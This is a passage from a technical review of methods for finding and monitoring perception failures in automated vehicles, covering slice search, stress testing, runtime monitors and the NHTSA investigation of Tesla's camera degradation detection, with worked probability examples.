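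The method needs labels for every condition it retests. There were none for cars on trailers, so the experts could not check that suggestion. The failures occurred with real sensors, but the retest used the same collection of recordings that had prompted the suggestions, so testing on new recordings would be a stronger test.

### Searching labelled data for weak slices

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a describable property, such as "pedestrians at night in rain". If every pedestrian in a test set is labeled with such properties, a program can calculate the miss rate for every combination of them. SliceLine, a search algorithm for tabular data, ranks these combinations by a score based on both error rate and slice size.

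Images rarely come with these labels, and adding them by hand is expensive. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) generates them with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method cuts each pedestrian out of the image, uses CLIP to match the cutout to a description such as "adult" or "young", and passes the labels and the detector's results to SliceLine.

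CLIP's mistakes make weak slices look stronger than they are. Suppose 60% of the people it labels as children are children, and 95% of those it labels as adults are adults. The detector misses 20% of the supposed children and 10% of the supposed adults. If x and y are the true miss rates for children and adults, then

0.60x + 0.40y = 20%

0.05x + 0.95y = 10%

which gives x ≈ 27% and y ≈ 9%. The true rates differ by a factor of three, while the labels show a factor of two. Gannamaneni and colleagues corrected their results in this way after checking 60 images per attribute by hand. The label "young" was right in 69% of cases on one dataset and in only 42% on another. The correction assumes that the detector misses wrongly labelled children as often as correctly labelled ones. Their experiments showed that this kind of assumption does not always hold, perhaps because a child who is too dark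 or blurred for CLIP is also difficult for the detector.

The method was tested on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which also had human labels for comparison. A classifier failed to recognise that the photograph showed a person in 5.6% of cases. The seven weakest slices that the method reported all involved hats. For women with hats, the true error rate was 69%, while the estimate was 38% with CLIP's raw labels and 61% with the corrected ones. For the other six slices, the corrected estimates were 4 to 18 percentage points too high, which is safer than being too low.

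On BDD100K, an American driving dataset, a detector had an average error rate of about 6% for pedestrians. In one slice containing 14% of the pedestrians, the estimated rate was 22%. For a model trained on Cityscapes, the estimate rose from 1.5% to 10.5% in a slice with 9% of the pedestrians. The weak slices for both models often involved occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. Gannamaneni and colleagues had removed pedestrians who appeared very small, so distance is unlikely to explain the differences. On railway images, the weak slices involved age.

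All these failures occurred on real camera images. But the search covers only the attributes on its list, so it cannot identify wheelchair users as a triggering condition unless somebody has listed wheelchairs.

### How many slices look weak by chance?

The more slices a program tests, the more of them will look weak by luck. Suppose each pedestrian has 20 yes-or-no attributes. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of attributes and four combinations of yes and no for each pair, which makes 760 slices. An engineer tests each slice for a raised miss rate at the 5% level, so a slice with an ordinary miss rate has a 5% chance of looking weak. Even if the detector has no weak slice at all,

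760 × 0.05 = 38

slices will look weak on average. With combinations of three attributes, there are 9,120 slices and about 456 false alarms. Common sense offers little protection, because an engineer can usually think of a reason why people with rucksacks next to parked vans should be hard to detect.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A slice is then flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 760, or about 0.000066, and the chance of even one false alarm among the 760 tests is at most 5%.

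This correction makes real weaknesses harder to find. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians on average but 20% of those in one slice, and the test set has 100 people from that slice. Without the correction, 16 misses are enough to report the slice, and the chance of seeing at least that many is 87%. With the correction, it takes 24 misses, and the chance falls to 19%. Raising the chance back to nearly 90% would take about 300 people from the slice, and the extra 200 may be very hard to find if the group is rare.

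The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05 / 760, and reports every slice up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. On average, at most 5% of the reported slices are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Another option is to search one half of the data and test the suspicious slices on the other half. At the 5% level, about 2 of the 38 false alarms would also pass the second test. However, each step has only half the data.

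In most of their experiments, Gannamaneni and colleagues counted a slice as weak if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average. Together with SliceLine's bias toward larger slices, this threshold filters out many small slices whose error rates are high only by chance, but it does not rise with the number of slices examined.

### Searching without a list of attributes

A neural network turns each image into a series of numbers, called features, and similar images usually get similar numbers. Some methods search this feature space for regions where failures are concentrated, so they need no attribute labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three of these methods on the celebrity photographs and examined the first cluster each returned.

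| Method | Images in the cluster | Error rate | Share of all failures | Description of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | Very general |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | None |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | Mentions hats |

Spotlight's cluster consists almost entirely of failures, but an engineer would not know which images to collect to fix the problem. None of the three clusters overlapped much with the five weakest slices according to the human labels. The clusters may contain weaknesses that nobody has listed, which is the main attraction of clustering, but somebody still has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

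Vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image, help with that step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe a method from Apple that starts with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model suggests situations that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and derives others from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then judges how well each description fits each object. The fit is

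c = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The method keeps a description if the detector's error rate rises with c. If the vision-language model merely imagines that a description fits, there should be no steady rise.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images of everyday objects, German streets and faces. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for object detectors, and annotators marked the examples. For a known slice, the main measure is the share of the ten highest-ranked objects that belong to it. GH-ESD scored 0.73. HiBug2, which searches combinations of automatically generated tags, scored 0.63, and two older methods scored 0.31 and 0.28. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, 36% of them related to a known one, while GH-ESD produced 102, 74% of them related. Tags are poor at expressing relationships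 such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

The benchmark is easier than real work because its makers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. The test for a rising error rate is also prone to false alarms because it picks the steepest rise among many small groups of objects. However, a rank correlation test gave almost the same overall accuracy and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

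There is some evidence that the slices are useful. When Zhang and colleagues gave more weight in training to bicycles partly hidden by a person, the average precision for all bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all bicycle images without this weighting raised it to only 28.6.

Most of the method's success comes from the language model's prior knowledge. The model's suggestions alone scored 0.62 on the benchmark, while those derived from the images alone scored 0.21. The method may therefore be better at confirming familiar difficulties than at finding surprising ones. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that statistics may not reveal failures that are rare in the test data.

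### Does the condition cause the failure?

A slice can pass every statistical test without its description being the cause. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people with umbrellas and 10% of other people. The umbrellas may be confusing it, or the rain may be, since most umbrellas appear in rain. Engineers can find out by rendering the same scenes four times in a simulator, changing only the umbrella and the rain. They might get these miss rates:

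| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Without umbrella | 8% | 23% |
| With umbrella | 8% | 23% |

Adding an umbrella doesn't change the miss rate, while adding rain nearly triples it. Umbrellas only looked harmful because 80% of pedestrians with umbrellas were in rain, compared with about 13% of those without. More training images of umbrellas in dry weather would waste money. The fourth version of the scenes, with both rain and an umbrella, is worth rendering because conditions can interact. If its miss rate were 40%, the combination would itself be a triggering condition.

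Engineers can estimate the effect of one condition in recorded data, such as rain, by comparing pedestrians who are alike in other respects, since they cannot replay the scene with only that condition changed. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, applied this method to 24,424 pedestrians in simulated street scenes. The simulator built each pedestrian from one of a set of digital figures. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, did worst on figures 9 and 23. The researchers paired pedestrians built from these figures with the most similar pedestrians built from a better-recognised figure, using properties such as distance, size and the visible share of the body, and then compared the intersection over union for the two figures.

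| Compared with figure 4 | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Figure 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |

Figure 9 had mostly appeared in difficult positions, and its weakness almost vanished once the comparison accounted for those positions. Figure 23's weakness remained, so the figure's visual appearance is probably the cause. More training images would make sense for figure 23 but not for figure 9.

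Matching is weaker evidence than rendering a scene twice, because it controls only for recorded properties. The study also excluded pedestrians the network missed completely, so it explains poor outlines better than it explains missed detections.

### Generated images of rare groups

An image generator can produce hundreds of images of a case that a test set may lack, such as a man in a reclining wheelchair. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses* describes PromptAttack, a method published in 2023 that uses an image generator to look for errors in groups that match the operational design domain. Engineers turn a combination of attributes into a text prompt, generate images from it and run the perception model on them.

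Tests on generated images need a generator that can depict the relevant group and a way to check its images. Suppose the generator leaves the person out of 10% of the images. A good detector reports nobody in those images, and each one is wrongly counted as a miss. If the apparent miss rate is 12%, the detector has actually missed 2 of every 90 people, or about 2%. Gannamaneni and colleagues also warn that generated images can differ from camera images in ways that bias the result. A failure on generated images is therefore a reason to photograph real examples, but it is not yet evidence of an insufficiency on the road.

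### Searching a simulator and repeating the failures on a track

In a driving simulator, engineers can vary scenario parameters such as when a pedestrian starts moving. If they also score each run by how close it comes to an accident, an optimisation algorithm can concentrate on parameter values that produce near-accidents, instead of spending most of its time on harmless runs.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a rare case in which researchers repeated simulated failures with a real car. In their scenario, a car running the open-source driving software Apollo turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three parameters set when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. The score was

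ρ = smallest distance between car and pedestrian − 2.5 m

measured from centre to centre, and a run with a negative score counted as unsafe. The researchers drew parameter values at random for 1,294 simulated runs, and 2% of these were unsafe. This percentage says little about real traffic, because it depends on the ranges they chose. The unsafe runs did not follow any simple rule, so a few hand-picked tests would probably not have revealed the pattern.

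The researchers then ran seven of the test cases on a track in California, with a real lidar on the car and a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. The simulation clearly helped identify which cases were dangerous, but it was much less exact about distances. For one case it predicted a minimum distance of 2.23 metres, while the minimum in four track runs ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres. Part of this variation may come from the equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

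Track tests are also slow. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half day. The score applies to the car as a whole, so a bad result does not show whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault. Engineers looking for perception insufficiencies also have to examine the detector's output for each unsafe run.

### Adaptive stress testing

Three fixed parameters cannot describe every way in which an encounter might develop. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to collision avoidance systems for aircraft, searches over whole sequences of events. At each moment the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sudden step by the pedestrian or a missed frame. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to find the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. In other words, it maximises

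Σ log p(xₜ)

over all sequences of disturbances x₁, x₂, … that lead to a collision.

Suppose a collision can follow either from ten missed frames in a row or from a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road and three missed frames. With the independent 5% miss rate from the earlier town car example, the first sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. If a pedestrian suddenly steps out in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the second has a probability of 0.001 × 0.05³, or 1 in 8 million. The search should return the second sequence, which is more useful to know about.

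The method needs a simulator and a probability for every disturbance, and if the probabilities are wrong, it finds the wrong failures. For example, if low sun makes missed detections cluster, ten misses in a row may be the more likely cause of a failure. The results are difficult to confirm with real sensors because nobody can make a real camera miss a pedestrian in three chosen frames.

### Scenarios written by language models

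Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (October 2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that search by reinforcement learning can take millions of runs and lacks general knowledge about the world. Their alternative uses two language models that run on a laptop. One writes scenarios based on a description of the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements. The other criticises the scenarios, and the first revises them. A program then checks the format, and a simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the system under test fails often enough, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes different ones.

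The system was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a room in the right order without hitting obstacles. Hodge and colleagues generated 512 scenarios with the language models and 512 with each of two random generators. The robot succeeded in about 80% of the runs with random scenarios. It succeeded less often and had more collisions in the scenarios written by the language models. In the worst one, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 89 collisions in 50 runs.

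The comparison favours the language models, however, because they usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators used numbers from across the permitted range. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much the language models' arrangement contributed. Hodge and colleagues identify triggering conditions by grouping failures according to the language model's descriptions, so these conditions are only correlated with failure. Moving the cluster away from the starting point and leaving everything else in place would test whether it causes the failures.

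The robot sensed its surroundings with seven simulated lidar beams and did not have to recognise anything in a camera image. The experiment therefore shows that language models can produce difficult layouts for a navigation program. It does not show that they can find what a pedestrian detector misses. Hodge and colleagues have not yet tried the scenarios on a physical robot.

### Injecting sensor insufficiencies

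Engineers can also degrade the sensor data directly, without specifying a triggering condition, to test how much degradation the driving software tolerates. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* (Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues, 2024) lists typical lidar insufficiencies and a way to imitate each one. A program deletes all points beyond a certain distance to imitate the reduced range in fog or snowfall. It adds random points to imitate the effects of mirrors and wet roads, and noise to imitate a dirty sensor cover. If a car has several kinds of sensor, the engineers have to degrade all of them consistently, since fog also affects the camera.

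In a simulated test at up to 80 km/h, limiting the lidar's range to 45 metres did no harm. At 30 metres, 66% of the runs ended in a collision, and at 20 metres all of them did. Much the same result could be expected from simple mechanics, since stopping from 80 km/h within 45 metres requires braking at 5.5 m/s², and stopping within 30 metres requires 8.2 m/s², even without any delay. The effect of noise would have been harder to predict. The car behaved hazardously in every run once the noise level reached 0.75%, but collisions began only at about 6%.

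To turn these results into a risk, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues multiplied the collision rate by the severity of the crash and by the probability of the condition. A lidar range of 20 metres had a higher risk than 15 metres because they assumed that it occurs more often. They numbered the levels of visibility from 0 to 5 and set the probability of reaching level k at e^(−k), so each level is about 2.7 times rarer than the one before. This formula is convenient but isn't based on weather measurements. The simulation shows what the driving software does when the lidar's range shrinks to 20 metres, but only recordings with a real lidar can show which fog, snow or dirt reduces the range that much.

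## Can a system in operation notice that its perception is failing?

Developers will not find every triggering condition before release, and even known ones, such as fog, come and go during a drive. A runtime monitor estimates, while the car is driving, whether its perception output is reliable. Conventional checks such as watchdogs and checksums accept an empty object list that arrives intact and on time, even if the model has missed an object, so a perception monitor has to use evidence about the scene or the model.

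Missed detections are the hardest failures for a monitor to catch because they leave no box or score to check. To catch a missed pedestrian, for example, the monitor has to find the pedestrian in the image, which is the detector's own task. Practical monitors therefore look for indirect signs that a miss is likely, such as a blurred image or unusual activity inside the network.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

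*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the problem they are meant to detect. Operational design domain (ODD) monitoring checks whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for inputs on which the particular model gives a wrong output, whether or not they resemble the training data. The paper applies these categories to runway detection for landing aircraft, but they apply equally to cars, as these invented examples show.

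| | Detector finds the pedestrian | Detector misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An adult crosses in daylight | An adult in a dark coat stands in front of a dark hedge |
| Unfamiliar image | Somebody crosses on stilts | A man crosses in a reclining wheelchair |

A perfect OOD monitor raises an alarm for both images in the bottom row. Its alarm for the stilts is needless, and it raises none for the dark coat, where the pedestrian is in danger. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor raises an alarm for both images in the right-hand column. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, argues that developers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, because an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of a wrong output.

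### Watching the input

Some monitors examine the image before the detector processes it. One way to do this is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the detector, so it becomes good at rebuilding those. In operation, the monitor calculates the reconstruction error

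E = (1/m) · Σ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)²

where xₖ is a value in the original image, x̂ₖ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt one, and m is the number of values. If E exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the image.

Like the simpler input checks in Hawkins's detector, this method is better at catching sensor defects, unusual lighting and bad weather than at catching a single unusual pedestrian. Suppose the man in the wheelchair fills 60 by 100 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, or 0.3% of it. Even if the autoencoder reconstructs him with five times the usual error, E rises by only about 1%.

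An input monitor also doesn't check whether the detector can handle a given image. Ferreira and colleagues consider this approach effective if engineers can define the ODD clearly and the detector is reliable throughout it. A detector with unknown insufficiencies does not meet the second condition.

### Watching the model's inner activity

Each layer of a detector turns the image into a set of numbers, called features. One monitoring method stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the fifth-nearest stored set. A large distance triggers an alarm. The monitor can detect only differences that appear in the network's features. If the features for the man in the wheelchair resemble those for a parked bicycle, the distance is small and the monitor raises no alarm.

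Other monitors learn from the detector's past mistakes. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, mark each frame as right or wrong, and train a second network to predict the mark from the detector's inner activity. Earlier monitors of this kind used the frame's average precision as the mark. *LFA* (2026), which presents a monitor for camera-based detectors, marks a frame as wrong if the detector missed even one labelled object, because average precision can hide individual misses.

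*TRIM* summarizes a detector's internal activity for each lidar scan in a series with a few statistics, then uses the sequence to predict misses that are happening or about to happen. On the nuScenes driving dataset, it identified failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one scan at a time. This may be because some problems, such as an object gradually disappearing behind another, develop over several scans.

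A monitor trained on a detector's past mistakes can learn from a miss only if somebody labelled the missed object. If the labelled data contain nobody in a reclining wheelchair, the monitor has no example of that miss and may have the same gap as the detector it checks.

### Watching the stated uncertainty

A detector gives each candidate object a score, and the simplest uncertainty monitor treats middling scores as uncertain. But networks are often overconfident, so researchers have looked for better estimates of uncertainty. One popular method is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. The monitor keeps dropout on during operation and runs the network several times on the same image.

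Suppose a shape beside the road gets pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The wide spread is a warning that the result depends on which neurons are on. If the man in the wheelchair gets 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, the network is wrong every time, but the scores are close together, so the monitor raises no alarm. Many detectors also discard low-scoring candidates, and in those detectors the monitor receives no score for him.

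The method also requires a lot of computation. Twenty runs per image at ten images a second means 200 runs a second, on a chip that may be too slow for even ten. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical use. An uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition also may not suit another.

### Watching the output over time

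A consistency monitor compares the object lists from successive frames, because real objects do not vanish and reappear. If a pedestrian is on the list in frames 1 to 5, absent in frames 6 and 7 and back in frame 8, the detector probably missed the pedestrian twice. Other rules check for sudden jumps in position, changes of class, or boxes of an unusual size for their place in the image.

In Tempe, the system had already changed its classification of the woman twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that treated repeated changes of class as a sign of unreliable perception might have raised an alarm while there was still time to brake, although it might also have raised many needless alarms on other trips.

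Consistency checks take little computation because they need only the object list. Their main limit is that they can't reveal a miss unless the detector has found the object at least once. If a pedestrian is missing from every frame, the list is still consistent. The checks also reveal misses with some delay. An object that vanishes in frame 6 may have gone behind a van, and a miss becomes the more likely explanation only when the object returns in frame 8.

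### Watching for disagreement with a second model or sensor

A second detector can find a pedestrian that the first one misses. Ferreira and colleagues write that the members of such an ensemble should be good, independent and sufficiently numerous. Independence is the hardest to achieve. As with differential testing, networks trained on the same data share its gaps and wrong labels, even if their architectures differ. In operation they also receive the same image, so glare or a hedge in the scene affects all of them.

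Two detectors' individual error rates do not show how often both miss the same pedestrian. If each misses 5% of pedestrians, both could miss the same ones between 0% and 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 0.25%. Engineers have to measure this rate on pedestrians whom both detectors could have missed, and those measurements omit the groups that nobody labelled.

A second type of sensor shares fewer causes of failure. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that checks whether a camera network's division of the scene into objects fits the shapes measured by a lidar. Another compares the detections from two cameras and treats an object found in only one image as a possible miss. But sensors can also fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 40% in fog, and 1% of encounters happen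 in fog. Each sensor's average miss rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

If the misses were independent overall, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian in 0.0139² of encounters, or about 1 in 5,200. Even if they are independent within each kind of weather, the actual figure is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.40² ≈ 0.0017

or about 1 in 590, and 94% of these joint misses happen in fog. Now replace the lidar with a radar that misses 3% of pedestrians in any weather. On average it is more than twice as bad as the lidar, but the camera and radar together miss only about 1 pedestrian in 2,400. For monitoring, it matters less how good the second sensor is on average than whether it works when the first one does not.

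Disagreement between sensors does not by itself show which one is wrong. A radar may report a metal drain cover that the camera correctly ignores. A system will brake needlessly if it responds to every obstacle reported by either sensor, but if it waits for both to agree, the second sensor cannot make up for an obstacle the first one misses. Software can also respond badly to a disagreement, as Xing and colleagues' road sweeper did when only its lidar had detected a pedestrian.

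### How the monitors compare in tests

Monitors often do worse in other researchers' tests than in the papers that introduced them. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark in which this happened to several monitors. Most of the out-of-distribution (OOD) methods raised many false alarms and missed many failures when the benchmark measured how well they detected wrong outputs.

A newer experiment suggests the same. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used detector, would miss a person. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers each, and the monitor measures the angle between them. Training makes this angle small for images in which the detector found everyone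 and large for the others. Two random 64-component vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so meaningless features should normally trigger an alarm.

The researchers tested the monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs of people. They set its threshold to wrongly reject about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everyone. The table shows the percentage of people YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The last three columns come from COCO-O, the set of unfamiliar images described earlier.

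| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | – | – | – |
| Trained on the detector's misses | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training image | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM, another OOD method | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |

On ordinary photographs, the two OOD methods did little better than no monitor, as one would expect, because YOLOv8's misses there were mostly on familiar kinds of image. The trained monitor reduced the share of people missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled misses, while the OOD methods learned only what the training images looked like.

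That advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar images, where a car would need the monitor most. Zimmermann and colleagues write that their monitor beats the OOD methods on these images by large margins, but its average lead over the nearest-image method is only 1.4 percentage points, and on sketches it did worse than both OOD methods. Cars will rarely encounter sketches, so the three-point lead in bad weather is more relevant.

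These percentages are not a direct measure of safety, because they leave out the rejected images. A car cannot skip the stretches of road where its images are rejected. The car would also have to run DINO continuously alongside the detector, whereas the experiment computed DINO's features in advance.

Combining several monitors has worked well in at least one narrow task. Ferreira and colleagues describe an experiment in which a neural network steered a simulated taxiing aircraft under four different monitors. Together, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. A runway has far less variety than a city street, so the result may not carry over to cars.

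### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose perception is degraded in 1 of every 10,000 frames. A monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the degraded frames and, by mistake, in 1% of the others. These figures sound good, but by Bayes' rule the chance that perception is actually degraded when the alarm sounds is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.94%

One million frames, or about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, contain 100 degraded frames. The monitor catches 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, about one every ten seconds, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise only about one false alarm per 10,500 good frames. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Zimmermann and colleagues allowed, it would raise one about every two seconds.

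Requiring three alarms in a row would help a great deal if false alarms were independent, but they cluster, just as missed detections do. A tunnel entrance that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. If false alarms were independent, a false triple would occur only once in a million frames, and the monitor would still catch 0.95³, or 86%, of degraded sequences of three frames. If degraded frames also always came in long runs, about 99% of triple alarms would be correct.

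Engineers can also reduce alarms by ignoring errors that are not hazardous. Salvi and colleagues treat a missed car as hazardous only if it lies within a region of interest in front of the vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the hazard analysis to work out where, and at what speeds, a perception error could cause harm. This removes alarms about distant pedestrians and parked cars, but hazardous errors are still just as rare, so the base rate remains a problem.

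Drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms, which Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue, and a car that brakes for each one may be hit from behind. If engineers raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, the monitor misses more real failures.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation concerns a runtime monitor installed in millions of cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system that is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

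The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four reported crashes. It closed that stage on 18 March 2026. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and NHTSA writes that in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

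The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This does not mean that the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that Tesla did not expect it to affect the other six.

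On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and is examining six more incidents. There may be more relevant crashes, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla about most of the difficulties described above. It asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. It also requests the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, and how many of their training examples show fog, glare or dust. Finally, it asks whether updates meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility led to more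 missed detections.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how this affected drivers. It quotes public claims, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they match the system's capabilities. Drivers who believe such a claim have less reason to watch for fog themselves.

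Tesla's case for using only cameras is that extra sensors can make perception worse. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, summarises Musk's argument that conflicting sensor data create ambiguity that is riskier than relying on one sensor, and that adding radar lowers the effective signal-to-noise ratio. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese report based on the US news site Electrek, reports that Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no suitable radar existed at the time.

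Conflicts between sensors can cause needless braking if the rule for resolving them is poor, but they also give a monitor useful evidence. If a radar reports a vehicle where the cameras show only haze, the cameras may be failing. Without radar, the degradation detection system has to assess the cameras mainly from their own images, so the glare that hides the vehicle ahead can also cause errors in the monitor. Tesla has stated that it developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

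The case does not show that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. NHTSA has published no comparison with similar cars that have radar, and no figures for how often Tesla's monitor correctly detects poor visibility. The agency refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a finding, a recall or a decision to close the investigation.

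### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the car can then do something safer than carry on. The most common approach is to switch to a simpler control program that does not need the suspect perception output. Ferreira and colleagues consider this difficult for cars, because even a simple program needs to know where the road and the other vehicles are. The choice is often between handing control to the driver, which is dangerous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

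Some failures allow a milder response. Software can remove haze from an image and run the detector again, or the car can rely on a backup sensor. If the detector is uncertain whether an object is a car or a lorry, the system can report the broader class "vehicle" and still brake for it. The car can also store the suspect images so that engineers can label them and retrain the model, though this helps only on later trips.

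Slowing down is useful against many kinds of failure, and a needless reduction in speed costs less than a needless emergency stop. How much the car has to slow down depends on who will do the braking. If the detector can reliably find obstacles up to a distance d, the highest speed v at which the car can still stop in time satisfies

v · t + v² / (2a) = d

where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. Suppose fog has cut d to 60 metres and the car brakes at 7 m/s². If the car brakes by itself after half a second, it can travel at about 92 km/h. If it has to alert a driver who needs two seconds to react, the limit is about 65 km/h.

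At 120 km/h, a car covers 67 metres in those two seconds, so the driver would hit a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead before touching the brake. Even a car that braked instantly would hit it at about 59 km/h. In the invented town example, the car has one second before it must brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and a monitor that waits for three alarms in a row uses at least a fifth of that second. On the motorway, the monitor has to raise the alarm while the fog is still thin enough for the car to slow down in time, but thin fog is harder to distinguish from conditions that the detector can handle.

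## How much testing would show that few triggering conditions remain?

Monitors and lower speeds reduce the risk from triggering conditions, but a manufacturer still has to decide before release whether the remaining risk is low enough. Under ISO 21448, the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

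### The acceptance formula

Burton defines an acceptably safe system by a weighted share of inputs:

[ Σ P(i) over all inputs i for which A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold ] / [ Σ P(i) over all inputs i for which A(i) holds ] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain (ODD). A and G are the assumptions and guarantees of the safety contract, M(i) is the system's output, and AC is the lowest tolerable share.

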